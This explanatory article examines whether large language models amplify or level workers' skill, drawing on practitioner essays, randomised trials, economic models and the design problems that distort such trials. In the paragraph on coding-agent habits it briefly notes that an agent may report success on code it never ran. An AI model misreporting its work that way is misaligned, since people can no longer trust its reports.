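# Do large language models mainly amplify the skill of the person using them?

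## What does it mean to say that LLMs amplify skill?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and working methods, and then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. Many experienced people who use LLMs at work call them force multipliers, meaning that they help skilled workers a lot and unskilled workers little. Others think that LLMs mostly help less skilled workers, or that they will soon do the work without human help. All three views are predictions about who gains, and each depends on what "skill" and "using an LLM" mean.

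### Assistants, agents and two kinds of skill

People use LLMs in two ways. An assistant suggests text or answers, and a person accepts, edits or rejects each one. An agent carries out many steps itself between one instruction and the next. *LLMs are Digital Skeleton Keys* (Furze, 2026) quotes the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message, changes the program and runs it again. *Agentic Engineering Patterns* (Willison, 2026) treats this ability to run code as the defining feature, because the agent can then test its work without a person guiding each turn. An agent's user therefore exercises judgement mainly when setting the goal and inspecting the result, rather than at every suggestion.

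Skill also comes in two kinds. Domain expertise is command of the particular problem at hand. This differs from job title or years of service, so a programmer with a twenty-year career may have none of it in code she first opened this morning. AI-use skill is the ability to instruct an AI system and to sift and check what it returns. Willison (2025), in *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, thinks people underrate AI-use skill. He calls writing code with an LLM "difficult and unintuitive", and says it takes effort to learn the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

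People disagree about how much skill at using AI differs from expertise in the subject. In *LLMs reward expertise*, Sean Goedecke argues that the most important skill in prompting is expertise in the subject of the prompt. His example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Tao wrote short messages, pushed back gently when an answer looked too complex, proposed his own next steps and almost never took the model's. Goedecke argues that anyone can copy these habits, but they won't get Tao's results without knowing enough mathematics to notice what looks odd. He says the same of his own trade, where he would rather know one codebase well than have a deep general understanding of software. If he is right, skill at using AI is largely domain expertise, and a course in prompting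 tricks would teach rather little.

### The force multiplier view

The term "force multiplier" comes from military planning, where it means anything that lets a unit do what only a larger unit could otherwise do. If satellite navigation lets a force match one five times its size, the multiplier is five. The multiplier can vary for the same equipment, and estimates for one type of tanker aircraft run from 1.5 to 6. Software developers have borrowed the term for AI. Pietschsoft's *AI Doesn't Make Great Developers, It Amplifies Skills You Already Have* (2026), a typical example, adds that developers who lack judgement also produce more code with AI, but that more code is not better software. Whether AI multiplies a weak worker's output may therefore depend on whether the measure of output includes quality.

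Amplification means that AI adds more output for skilled users than for unskilled ones, so the absolute gap between them widens. Justin Skycak, who writes about learning mathematics, illustrates this in *AI Tools Are Multipliers, Not Equalizers* with made-up numbers rather than data. He supposes that AI takes a weak user from 1 to 10 and a strong one from 10 to 100. Both improve tenfold, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one, but the difference grows from 9 to 90. This is what he means when he says that multipliers widen the gap.

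In the newsletter *The elephant in the room* (2026), Josh Comeau, a web developer who teaches programming, concludes that AI has a "multiplying effect" on technical skills that people already have. Comeau's main example is Matt Perry, who created Motion, a widely used animation library. Perry set out to close 60 reported issues in the first quarter of 2026 and closed 160 with the help of AI. He also finished a major restructuring in one January afternoon, though he had planned it for the second quarter. Comeau contrasts Perry with people who post on a forum for "vibe coding", which means building software by prompting alone, without reading the code. One of them had built three working prototypes this way, then spent three hours prompting the AI to fix a single fault, without success. The poster finally opened the files and fixed it by hand in thirty seconds, by changing one line.

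Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, lists habits that help when working with coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, starting with automated tests. If a project has thorough tests, an agent can make a change, run the tests and repair whatever it broke. Without them, it may report success on code that it never ran, or damage an unrelated feature without anyone noticing. Good documentation lets an agent use one part of a system without reading that part's code. Planning, careful review and patient manual testing for edge cases also matter more when code is written faster. Because senior engineers already do most of these things, Willison concludes that "AI tools amplify existing expertise". But part of this advantage seems to come from the project rather than the person, since a beginner who joins a team with excellent tests benefits from them too.

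Gergely Orosz, another well-known writer on software, called the tools a "massive multiplier for experienced devs" in a passage that Willison reposted in April 2025. He meant developers who already know exactly what they want to build, so the model only has to keep up with them.

This testimony comes from people who know the work, so it deserves some weight, but it is weak evidence about who gains more. Comeau compares one of the world's leading specialists, working on a library he wrote himself, with strangers who complained on a forum. Nobody knows how many issues Perry would have closed without AI, or how many beginners built what they wanted and posted nothing. Comeau was also launching a course in the same newsletter, and so has an interest in concluding that learning is still worthwhile.

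A randomised trial deals with the first two problems by assigning some people at random to work with AI and the rest to work without it, then comparing the results. Because chance decides who gets the tool, the two groups are alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the AI. To learn who gains most, researchers also measure each person's skill beforehand and compare the AI's effect on stronger and weaker participants.

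Trials use different measures, such as minutes, grades or finished tasks. To put them on one scale, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which is the typical spread of scores in a group. If exam scores average 70 with an SD of 10, a tool that raises the average to 75 has an effect of 0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average person using the tool would then score higher than about 69% of those who worked without it. The same gain can be a different number of SDs in another group. Among hand-picked professionals whose scores have an SD of only 5, five points would be a full SD.

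### Levelling and substitution

Under levelling, the opposite of amplification, AI adds more output for unskilled users than for skilled ones, so the absolute gap between them narrows. Under substitution, AI does the task as well without the person as with them, so the person's skill makes no difference to the result. To illustrate the contrast with invented figures, suppose a novice produces 10 units of work alone and an expert produces 50.

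| | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| With AI, amplification | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| With AI, levelling | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| With AI, substitution | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Strong levelling and substitution can look almost the same in such a table, so a formal test of the three views also has to include the AI's score when it works alone.

In 2023 the first trials suggested that AI narrows performance gaps between workers. In one, published by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school and colleagues, consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and the gap between the stronger and weaker halves shrank from 22% to 4%. Mollick wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that AI was already a "leveler" across much professional work, but he did not assume it would stay one. GPT-4 might not have been good enough to help the best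 people, or they might have needed more practice with it. In either case, AI might turn out to be an escalator, with everyone improving and relative positions staying much the same. Or it might be a kingmaker, with some people having a natural or learned gift for working with AI and gaining by orders of magnitude while the rest gain a little.

Mollick's categories do not exactly match the force multiplier view. An escalator that doubles everyone's output is amplification by Skycak's arithmetic, but one that adds ten units to everyone's output is not, because the gap between people stays the same. The kingmaker category also involves a different skill. Comeau and Goedecke expect AI to favour people who know the subject, while Mollick's kings and queens are people who are good with AI, who may or may not be the same people.

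Mollick also reported a chief executive's forecast of substitution, mixed with some levelling. The executive, who had a few hundred engineers, told a panel that within eighteen months he would need 20% of them and could hire them out of high school. Mollick thought this wrong, because a job bundles many tasks and AI is good at some and poor at others. In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, the programmer Tom MacWright worried that programming might still drift from a skilled trade to an unskilled one, with pay to match. Goedecke counters that for many tasks the hard part is telling the model exactly what kind of solution one wants, and that this stays hard however strong the model becomes. Much of the disagreement over substitution depends on whether he is right.

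Some developers hold two of the views at once. Stannard, in *There Has Never Been a Better Time to be a Junior Developer*, calls AI coding assistants "the great equalizer" but stands by an earlier essay in which he argued that the future of AI belongs to experienced operators with good taste. In his account, juniors who practise deliberately overtake seniors who refuse to adapt.

### How far the power-tool analogy goes

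Developers often explain the force multiplier view by comparing LLMs to woodworking tools. Willison (2025) wrote that quitting programming because of LLMs would be like quitting carpentry because of the table saw. He also reposted a comment from the forum Hacker News, which said that somebody must still understand the basics and that the new tool is more productive but more likely to take off a finger.

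Much of this is sound. A carpenter with a saw chooses the job, sets up the cut and notices when the edge is crooked. Someone with an LLM likewise picks the problem, describes it and judges the answer, and Tao's conversation shows a person doing all three well. But the analogy does not by itself favour amplification. A reader of Mollick's essay gave the example of the chainsaw, which helped skilled axemen a little and unskilled ones a great deal, because the engine did most of what the unskilled could not. Both groups then became beginners with the chainsaw, and only later did new masters appear, such as people who carve sculptures with one.

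The history of woodworking and manufacturing is no simpler. Erlich, in *New Tools, New Materials, New Methods*, a chapter of his history of Massachusetts carpenters, records that portable power saws sped up cutting after the Second World War and made older carpenters fear for their jobs. The trade also split into narrow specialities, but he attributes that more to new materials such as drywall than to the saws. For the nineteenth century, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, used an 1899 US government survey that compared the same products made by hand and by machine. Skilled craftsmen's average share of the working time fell from 43% with hand methods to 12% with machine methods. Powered machinery explained only about 16% of the de-skilling, and the finer division of labour explained a good deal more. However, Katz and Margo, in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled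 Labor*, found no de-skilling in the American economy as a whole.

The clearest problem with comparing an LLM to a tool like a saw is that an LLM contains much of the written knowledge of the trade, while a saw contains none. People who could never have styled a web page can now ask an LLM and get what Goedecke calls "sort-of-okay" results. Invention & Technology's *How The Workbench Changed the Nature Of Work* distinguishes between tools that a worker uses and tools that a worker manages. Getting the right answer from a slide rule takes skilled handling, whereas getting it from a calculator takes pushing buttons. For some tasks an LLM is closer to the calculator, so the user's skill makes less difference to the result.

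An LLM's faults are also harder to see than a chainsaw's. Smitelli's *Large Chainsaw Model* notes that a chainsaw "tends to growl before it bites", so an operator who presses too hard or works with a dull chain can usually feel it. A wrong answer from an LLM reads as smoothly as a right one. Even experts have trouble with this. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, says that in half an hour he can now produce a project with a hundred recorded changes, attractive documentation and full tests, and that it looks identical to one made with great care. He cannot tell the difference even in his own work. Faults that are hard to see support the claim that LLMs amplify skill when an expert can catch what a novice misses, but weaken it when neither can.

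Unlike a saw, an agent can work unattended. Willison runs several agents at once, and by May 2026 he had stopped reading every line they wrote, even for software that other people depend on. He now treats an agent roughly as he once treated another team in a large company, using its work without inspecting it until something goes wrong. This makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose, and each success tempts him to trust the next result at the wrong moment. He still calls agents "amplifiers of existing experience" and says he leans on his 25 years as an engineer, but he now uses that experience differently. In October 2025 he thought a culture of code review was among the habits that helped most when working with agents, and seven months later he was skipping some of that review himself.

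LLMs improve every few months, and what people need to know to use them well changes too. By contrast, a carpenter who learned the table saw in 1950 could use the same machine for years and divide the work with it in the same way. A measurement of who gains from AI therefore holds for a particular model at a particular date.

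## What evidence would tell amplification from levelling and substitution?

Comparing the three views takes five measurements: the output of skilled people without AI (S₀) and with it (S₁), the output of unskilled people without AI (U₀) and with it (U₁), and the AI's score by itself (M). Under amplification, S₁ − S₀ should be larger than U₁ − U₀. Under levelling, it should be smaller. Under substitution, S₁ and U₁ should both equal M.

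Different views may hold at different skill levels. An AI that is better than a novice but worse than an expert may replace everything the novice does, while the expert still improves on its answers. Two groups of different skill could also score the same as each other and above the AI working alone (M). That would be complete levelling without substitution, because both groups would add the same amount to what the AI can do.

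### Doing better with AI and gaining more from it

Experts probably get better results from LLMs than beginners do, as people who call LLMs force multipliers often point out, but experts got better results before LLMs existed too. Amplification and levelling both allow S₁ to be larger than U₁, and only substitution rules it out. Terence Tao's success with ChatGPT is therefore consistent with both amplification and levelling. To distinguish the two, we would also need to know what Tao and a beginner would each have produced without it.

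A trial in Argentina shows how much the two claims can differ. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve between September and November 2025. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss and a report with text, a chart and a table, then wrote a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to have access to an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The less educated participants had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any further degree.

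Without the assistant, the more educated scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated. The assistant raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 SD and those of the more educated by 0.834 SD, which cut the gap to 0.139 SD. Someone who saw only the scores achieved with the assistant would still find the more educated ahead, and could easily mistake that for amplification.

Cruces and colleagues estimated all this with one equation, which is the standard way to test who gains more:

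score = b₀ + b₁ × educated + b₂ × AI + b₃ × (educated × AI)

"Educated" is 1 for the more educated group and 0 for the other, and "AI" is 1 for people with the assistant. The coefficient b₁ is the gap between the groups without AI, and b₂ is the gain of the less educated. The coefficient b₃, called the interaction, is the extra gain of the more educated. Amplification predicts a positive b₃ and levelling a negative one. If b₃ is zero, AI adds the same amount to both groups. In the Argentine trial, b₃ was 0.834 − 1.242, or about −0.41. It would have had to be −0.55 to close the gap.

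This is good evidence of levelling between more and less educated people, but weaker evidence about domain expertise. The researchers deliberately wrote a task that needed no knowledge of any firm or industry, so nobody in the trial was an expert in it.

### How the answer can change as AI improves

In an invented job, output equals planning skill (deciding what to make) times execution skill (making it). The two multiply because a good plan is worth little if nobody can carry it out. A novice has a skill of 1 in each, while an expert has 4 in planning and 2 in execution. An AI takes over execution, first at level 2, then at 4, then at 6, and finally takes over planning as well, at level 5.

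| What the AI does | Novice's output | Expert's output | Gap | Expert's output divided by novice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Execution at level 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Execution at level 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Execution at level 6 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 4 |
| Execution at level 6, planning at level 5 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

At level 2 the AI executes only as well as the expert, who gains nothing from it, while the novice's output doubles, so the gap between them narrows from 7 to 6. Above level 2 both workers hand execution to the AI, and each further level adds 4 units to the expert's output and 1 to the novice's, because each still does their own planning. The gap is back to 7 at about level 2.3 and reaches 18 at level 6. Once the AI also plans better than the expert, both workers hand over the whole job and the gap vanishes. A researcher who ran a trial at each stage would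 report levelling, then amplification, then substitution, from the same two people doing the same job.

The example also shows why the unit of measurement matters. At level 6 the novice produces six times as much as without AI and the expert three times as much, but the gap between them has grown from 7 units to 18. Researchers would call this levelling if they compared percentage gains and amplification if they compared gains in units.

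When two groups start close together, the one with the larger percentage gain usually has the larger gain in points too. According to a Harvard Business School summary of the 2023 trial with Boston Consulting Group, the weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%. If the weaker half starts at 100 and the stronger at 122, those are gains of 31 and about 13 points, so the weaker half gains more on either measure. When people are as far apart as a beginner and a leading specialist, the choice of measure can determine which of them gains more.

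An AI that plans less well than an expert can replace a novice without replacing the expert. If the AI in the invented job executes at level 6 but plans only at level 3, it produces 18 units by itself. The novice who delegates both tasks also produces 18 and adds nothing. The expert keeps the planning, produces 24 and adds 6. The gap between them is 6, down from 7, so a trial without an AI-alone score would show mild levelling but not that the novice had become unnecessary.

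### Benzell and Myers's model

The economists Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, worked out when this pattern appears in general. They treat a job as two tasks. A worker with skill L₁ in one and L₂ in the other produces

Y = (½L₁^ρ + ½L₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is a number no larger than 1 that sets how well strength in one task makes up for weakness in the other. At ρ = 1, output is simply the average of the two skills, and a strong point fully offsets a weak one. As ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes Y = √(L₁ × L₂), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas form. A worker who is very poor at one task then produces little, however good they are at the other. The invented job has the same form without the square root.

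An AI can do a task at level A. Each worker compares A with their own skill, L, and delegates the task if A is higher, so the formula uses the larger of the two. The effect on the output gap between the stronger and the weaker worker depends on how skills correlate across tasks and on how A compares with the two workers' skills.

If the stronger worker is better at both tasks and the AI does only one of them, inequality falls and then rises as the AI improves. While the AI's skill, A, lies between the two workers' skills in the automated task, only the weaker worker delegates, and the gap narrows. Once A passes the stronger worker's skill, both delegate, and any further improvement is worth more to the person who is better at the remaining task. This holds whenever ρ is below 1. For example, suppose the weaker worker has skills of 1 and 2, the stronger has 4 and 8, and the AI takes over the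 first task in a Cobb–Douglas job. The gap in output starts at 4.2, shrinks to 2.8 when the AI reaches level 4, returns to 4.2 at level 9, and grows to 5.7 at level 16.

The pattern changes if each worker is better at a different task. Benzell and Myers mention physicians, who may be analytical, empathetic or both. Suppose the more productive of two physicians is the better analyst and the other is better with patients. An AI that handles conversations with patients helps the analyst first, so the gap widens. An AI that handles the analysis helps the other physician, who catches up and then overtakes the analyst as the AI improves. The gap may then be as large as before, but with the other physician ahead. Benzell and Myers warn that a study that compares only the spread of output before and after could miss this reversal, so researchers have to follow individuals.

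To find out which case is more common, Benzell and Myers compared the mathematics and verbal scores of 1,618 Americans on the SAT, a university admissions test. The correlation was 0.61 overall and ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 across parts of the economy. They therefore expect AI to help weaker workers more while it is better than the weakest workers but worse than the best. This fits the ten studies they tabulated, of which seven found that AI narrowed the gap between workers and three that it widened the gap. In their revised paper, Benzell and Myers (2026) conclude that in many of the cases they studied "inequality decreases then increases". If they are right, some of the early levelling results could turn into amplification with better models, and the two sets of findings would not contradict each other.

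Skills that correlate positively in the population may correlate negatively within a firm. Benzell and Myers suppose that firms hire people of similar overall output, so a worker who is better than a colleague at one of two tasks will usually be worse at the other. Real hiring sorts people less perfectly, which would weaken the effect, but a trial among consultants at a firm that admits about 1% of applicants and a trial among the general public could still give opposite answers about the same AI.

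Benzell and Myers's model assumes that workers know when the AI is better than they are, and that everyone uses it equally well. Both assumptions are doubtful. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) relaxes them in a different model, in which skilled people are better at checking the AI's output. People who can tell right answers from wrong ones can put in effort where the AI has failed, while those who can't know only that it is usually right and may decide that the effort isn't worth it. Effort also builds skill in this model, so over time people collect at the high and low ends, with fewer in between. That would be a source of amplification that Benzell and Myers's model leaves out, although the result is theoretical and the size of the effect is unknown.

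### What a good test needs

Trials can test the three views only for the tasks they set. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that trials hold the tasks fixed and keep every worker in place, so questions about hiring and pay need other evidence. Within those limits, four features make a trial much more informative.

A score for the AI alone would help tell these effects apart. A three-arm test provides one by measuring people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same tasks, with the same scoring. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "human augmentation", where people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, where they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Most trials can show only augmentation. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many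 studies) by the same group, covers 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI, and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on the Boston Consulting Group trial, which compared three groups of consultants, one with no AI, one with GPT-4, and one with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. The trial did not score GPT-4's own answers as a separate arm, so it shows how much the consultants gained from GPT-4 but not how much they added to what GPT-4 could do alone.

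*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) makes the full comparison. The task was to decide how much stock to order, with advice from a conventional optimisation algorithm. People decided in one arm, an LLM decided in another, and in the third people decided after seeing the LLM's proposal. People with the LLM scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the other two arms. That gain of 0.05, about 10%, means that the people contributed something the LLM lacked. The average cannot show whether more skilled participants contributed more, so a test of amplification needs the same calculation at each skill level.

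If an expert writes a detailed prompt for the AI-alone arm, its score includes some of the expert's skill. A fairer version gives the AI the same instructions and documents as the participants and submits its first answer. Cruces and colleagues had already loaded their report into the assistant, so an AI-alone arm would have needed little more than the boss's email. They found that people who relied heavily on the assistant did well even when they put in little effort, which suggests that the assistant alone would have scored high.

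**Skill measured beforehand.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring both domain expertise and AI literacy before random assignment, with a test as well as self-ratings. Measurements taken afterwards may reflect some of the AI's effect. Benzell and Myers would go further and measure each worker's skill in each task separately, along with the AI's level in that task, since their model requires both to predict who gains.

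Many trials are also too small to answer the question. According to the guidelines, detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect an average effect. Suppose a trial splits its participants into equal halves by skill. Each half gives an estimate of AI's effect from half as many people, so its variance (roughly, the square of its margin of error) is twice that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate, and the trial needs four times as many people to offset this. That assumes the difference is as large as the average effect. If it is half as large, the trial needs sixteen times as many people. A small trial that finds "no difference" between novices and experts is therefore very weak evidence that AI affects them equally.

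Testing novices and experts separately can mislead, because an effect can be statistically significant among novices and fall just short among experts even when the two effects are almost the same size. The guidelines call for testing the interaction directly, as Cruces and colleagues did.

Testing people without AI after they have been working with it helps to show whether their good work reflected their own skill or the AI's. In the Argentine trial, participants lost access to the assistant as soon as they finished the task, then had to state the root cause of the problem for their boss and answer two multiple-choice questions. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than less educated participants who had not, which is about a seventh of their gain on the task itself. More educated participants who had used AI still scored 0.2 SD higher than less educated participants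 who had used it. AI had narrowed the gap in what people could produce much more than the gap in what they could do by themselves. The test came minutes after the task and covered the same material, so it measured how well people had understood that problem and cannot show whether they would do better on a new one.

Studies need outcomes that someone has checked, because AI can make an answer look better while making it worse. The consultant trial included a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84% of consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the prompting overview. But the average coherence rating rose from 5.9 without AI to 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the overview. Measuring only coherence would therefore have made AI look helpful on a problem where it led to more wrong answers.

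A novice's prose usually has more room to improve than an expert's, so if scores reward fluent writing, AI will appear to level skill more than it does. Graders should also not know which answers came from people with AI. Cruces and colleagues had an LLM grade the answers, with a third of the marks for writing and two thirds for content. Two economics students who did not know who had used the assistant then marked a tenth of the answers by hand, with similar results.

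### What can distort the result

A maximum score limits how much strong participants can gain. If experts average 18 out of 20 without AI and novices average 10, AI can add at most 2 points to the experts' average and 10 to the novices', so the trial may show levelling even if AI amplifies skill. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on helping people work better with AI, had a severe ceiling effect, with 68% of answers to one task getting full marks. The LLM grader gave an average of 17.3 out of 20, compared with 11.8 from human graders, so much of the ceiling effect came from generous grading.

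The opposite problem is a floor. If a task is too hard for novices even with AI, they all score near zero, only experts can improve, and the result looks like amplification. Cruces and colleagues piloted their task to make sure less educated participants would find it difficult but possible. Some jobs, however, have a real ceiling, such as preparing invoices, which can't be made more accurate once they are correct. Levelling on such a task is genuine, but it is weak evidence about harder work.

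**Regression to the mean.** People who score unusually high or low on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, because luck was part of the first score. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) models an exam score as a student's ability plus the luck of the day. If luck has a standard deviation of 7 points, about 31% of students' scores would change by ten points or more between two exams even if their ability stayed the same.

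Suppose also that ability has an SD of 12 points, one of the values the paper tries, and that a researcher splits the class into halves by their first score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the halves will be about 22 points apart on the first exam and about 17 on the second. The gap shrinks by about a quarter even though nobody has used AI. A researcher who gave the whole class an LLM for the second exam would see the same narrowing even if the LLM had no effect, and might credit it to the LLM.

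When Mollick wrote up the consultant trial in One Useful Thing, a reader raised this objection to the finding that the weakest consultants had improved most. The reader also suggested the right check, which is to split the group without AI into weaker and stronger halves in the same way and see how much the weaker half improves. Luck affects both groups equally, so any narrowing of the gap beyond what happens without AI is a real effect. This comparison is possible because the trial included a test beforehand and a group without AI. A study that only compares the same people before and after they get AI has no such group.

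**Noisy measures of skill.** Even with a control group, luck in the first test puts some strong people in the weak group and some weak people in the strong group. The two groups then look more alike than they are, and so do their gains. With the same exam figures, only about three quarters of the variation in measured skill is real. If AI truly added one extra point of output for each extra point of ability, the data would show only about 0.75 points. The error shrinks the measured size of both amplification and levelling, so a noisy skill measure makes a trial more likely to find no difference. Job titles and years of service are probably noisier than a test.

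People choose whether to use AI, and early adopters are often more skilled or more motivated than non-users. If they produce more, AI may account for little of the difference. Usage data alone therefore tend to exaggerate how much AI helps skilled people.

Random assignment solves this problem less well now that many people refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described the difficulty in a trial it began in August 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work by hand. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and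 20 hours by hand. METR concluded that its estimate of the time saved was probably too low, and that it was likely missing the most active users.

Selection bias can also arise after random assignment, when people choose whether to use AI. In the Argentine trial, 16% of the people given the assistant never used it, and Cruces and colleagues suspect that 13% of those without it used some other AI. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the differences that random assignment had removed. They instead compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, which keeps the groups alike but probably understates the effect of using AI.

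Developers who refuse to work without AI will be missing from a trial like METR's. If they are also the most skilled, the trial will understate how much skilled people gain, and so understate amplification. If they are mostly weaker developers who depend on AI, it will understate levelling. A skill test for everyone invited, including those who decline, would show which group is missing.

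## When do less skilled workers gain more?

Customer support is a good place to look for levelling because companies already record how many problems each worker solves and how customers rate the help. *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is probably the best-known study of the question. It used such records to follow support workers at a company that was rolling out an assistant built on a GPT model. According to Cruces and colleagues, the 5,172 workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average with the assistant. Novices and less skilled workers solved roughly 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced gained little, so the gap narrowed in both percentage terms and number of problems solved. The 14% figure that Eastwood reported for the MIT Sloan business school comes from an earlier version of the study.

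The veterans worked a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, according to *Talent management in the age of generative AI*, an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

The company must have used a model older than GPT-4, because Stanford HAI's *Will Generative AI Make You More Productive at Work?* (2023) described the findings that April, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The company also did not assign the assistant at random, so the economists had to compare workers who already had it with workers who did not. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, although small differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gain of 30% for some workers and almost nothing for others.

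Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, read these results as a sign that the assistant spread the practices of the company's better workers. This kind of assistant learns from past conversations, and the ones that went well came disproportionately from the best workers, so the model learned to suggest the questions they asked and the fixes they tried. Its suggestions help newcomers work more like colleagues with years of experience. Those colleagues already work this way, but they still have to spend time reading the suggestions.

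The assistant sometimes went down, which gave the economists a rough test of how the support workers did without it. Brosch, Langer and colleagues note in *Task Expansion with Generative AI* that the workers kept their gains during these outages. If the assistant had only been answering for them, their output should have dropped back as soon as it stopped. They had apparently picked up some of the habits it suggested, so the gap between workers narrowed at least partly because the less skilled ones had improved.

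### Alibaba's randomised trial

From 23 January to 19 February 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested a similar tool on its shopping site Taobao. It randomly chose which of 5,940 customer support workers got an assistant built on Qwen, its own family of LLMs. The workers had been in the job for about four months on average, and none for more than a year. When a customer wrote in about a refund or a shipping fee, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore.

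Ni and colleagues found that, on average, access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. They then sorted the workers into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial.

| Workers, by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Effect of access on rating (points) | Effect on time to identify the problem |
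|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | −6.4% |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.19 | −10.4% |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | +0.08 | −10.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | −0.02 | −7.1% |
| Strongest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | −3.9% |

Less skilled workers' ratings improved more, and the top workers' ratings fell. But workers in the middle gained the most speed.

Using the tool was optional, and the weakest workers used it about twice as often as the strongest, which accounts for some of the narrowing of the gap between them. But the weakest also gained more per use. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using a suggestion to using one in every chat would raise a weak worker's rating by 2.1 points. By that estimate, if the weakest fifth had used the tool in only 18.3% of their chats, as the strongest did, they would have gained about 0.39 points, still more than any other group.

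These estimates probably overstate the effects on both the weakest and the strongest workers because of regression to the mean. Ni and colleagues sorted workers using four weeks of ratings, and the average worker received only about 37 in that time. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so luck alone would move a worker's average by about 0.3 points. Some workers were in the weakest fifth because of a run of angry customers, and their ratings would have recovered without AI. Comparing each fifth with control workers in the same fifth would remove this bias, but the regression as printed compares each fifth with one trend shared by all workers. The estimates are also close to the simple before-and-after changes among workers who had the tool, which were +0.80 for the weakest fifth and −0.16 for the strongest.

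Based on these figures, luck accounted for perhaps a fifth of the variation between workers' averages. That would be enough to raise the weakest group's average by about 0.2 points and lower the strongest group's by a little less, even without AI. Most of the weakest workers' gain remains after correcting for this, but more than half of the strongest workers' loss may be due to luck.

Some loss among the most skilled workers is still plausible, given the slight drop in veterans' quality in the earlier study. Ni and colleagues think the cause was multitasking. Taobao's support workers handle between two and three chats at once, and the strongest ones seem to have used the time they saved to switch to another customer. If they used the tool in every chat, they would spend an estimated 26.9% longer away from the current chat, though this result is only weakly significant, and take an estimated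 9.0% longer to reply.

Customer ratings also don't fully measure the quality of support. About 38% of chats led to another contact from the same customer about the same problem within three days. The assistant did not change that share on average or among the weakest workers, who pleased their customers more without solving more of their problems. Ni and colleagues attribute this to company rules, which set what a support worker may offer and which the assistant could not change.

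The trial also bears on a central claim of the force multiplier view, that skilled people catch the AI's mistakes. Ni and colleagues checked whether each suggested diagnosis matched the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat. The strongest workers used 19.7% of the suggestions that matched and 15.5% of those that didn't, while the weakest used 40.4% and 37.0%. Neither group was very selective, and the strongest were hardly more selective than the weakest. This is only mild evidence against the claim, because a worker who accepted a wrong diagnosis may also have recorded the wrong category, and nobody in the trial had long experience.

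### Writing

In a trial published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave some of 444 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, access raised writing quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83 standard deviations, and people who had done worse beforehand gained more.

*Innovation Economics #1*, a set of lecture notes that covers the trial, reports that people with ChatGPT stayed active for only about three minutes, on average, after they first pasted in a large block of text, so the tool mostly replaced their effort. It also reports that weaker writers improved, while stronger writers kept their usual quality and finished much faster, so a measure of quality alone would miss most of the stronger writers' gains.

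Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a similar effect in a real market. On Freelancer.com, people bid for short jobs with a price and a cover letter. On 19 April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a letter to fit the job advertisement. Cui and colleagues compared members with and without the button, measuring how well letters were tailored by their keyword overlap with the advertisement. The button improved tailoring, especially for people whose letters had been generic before.

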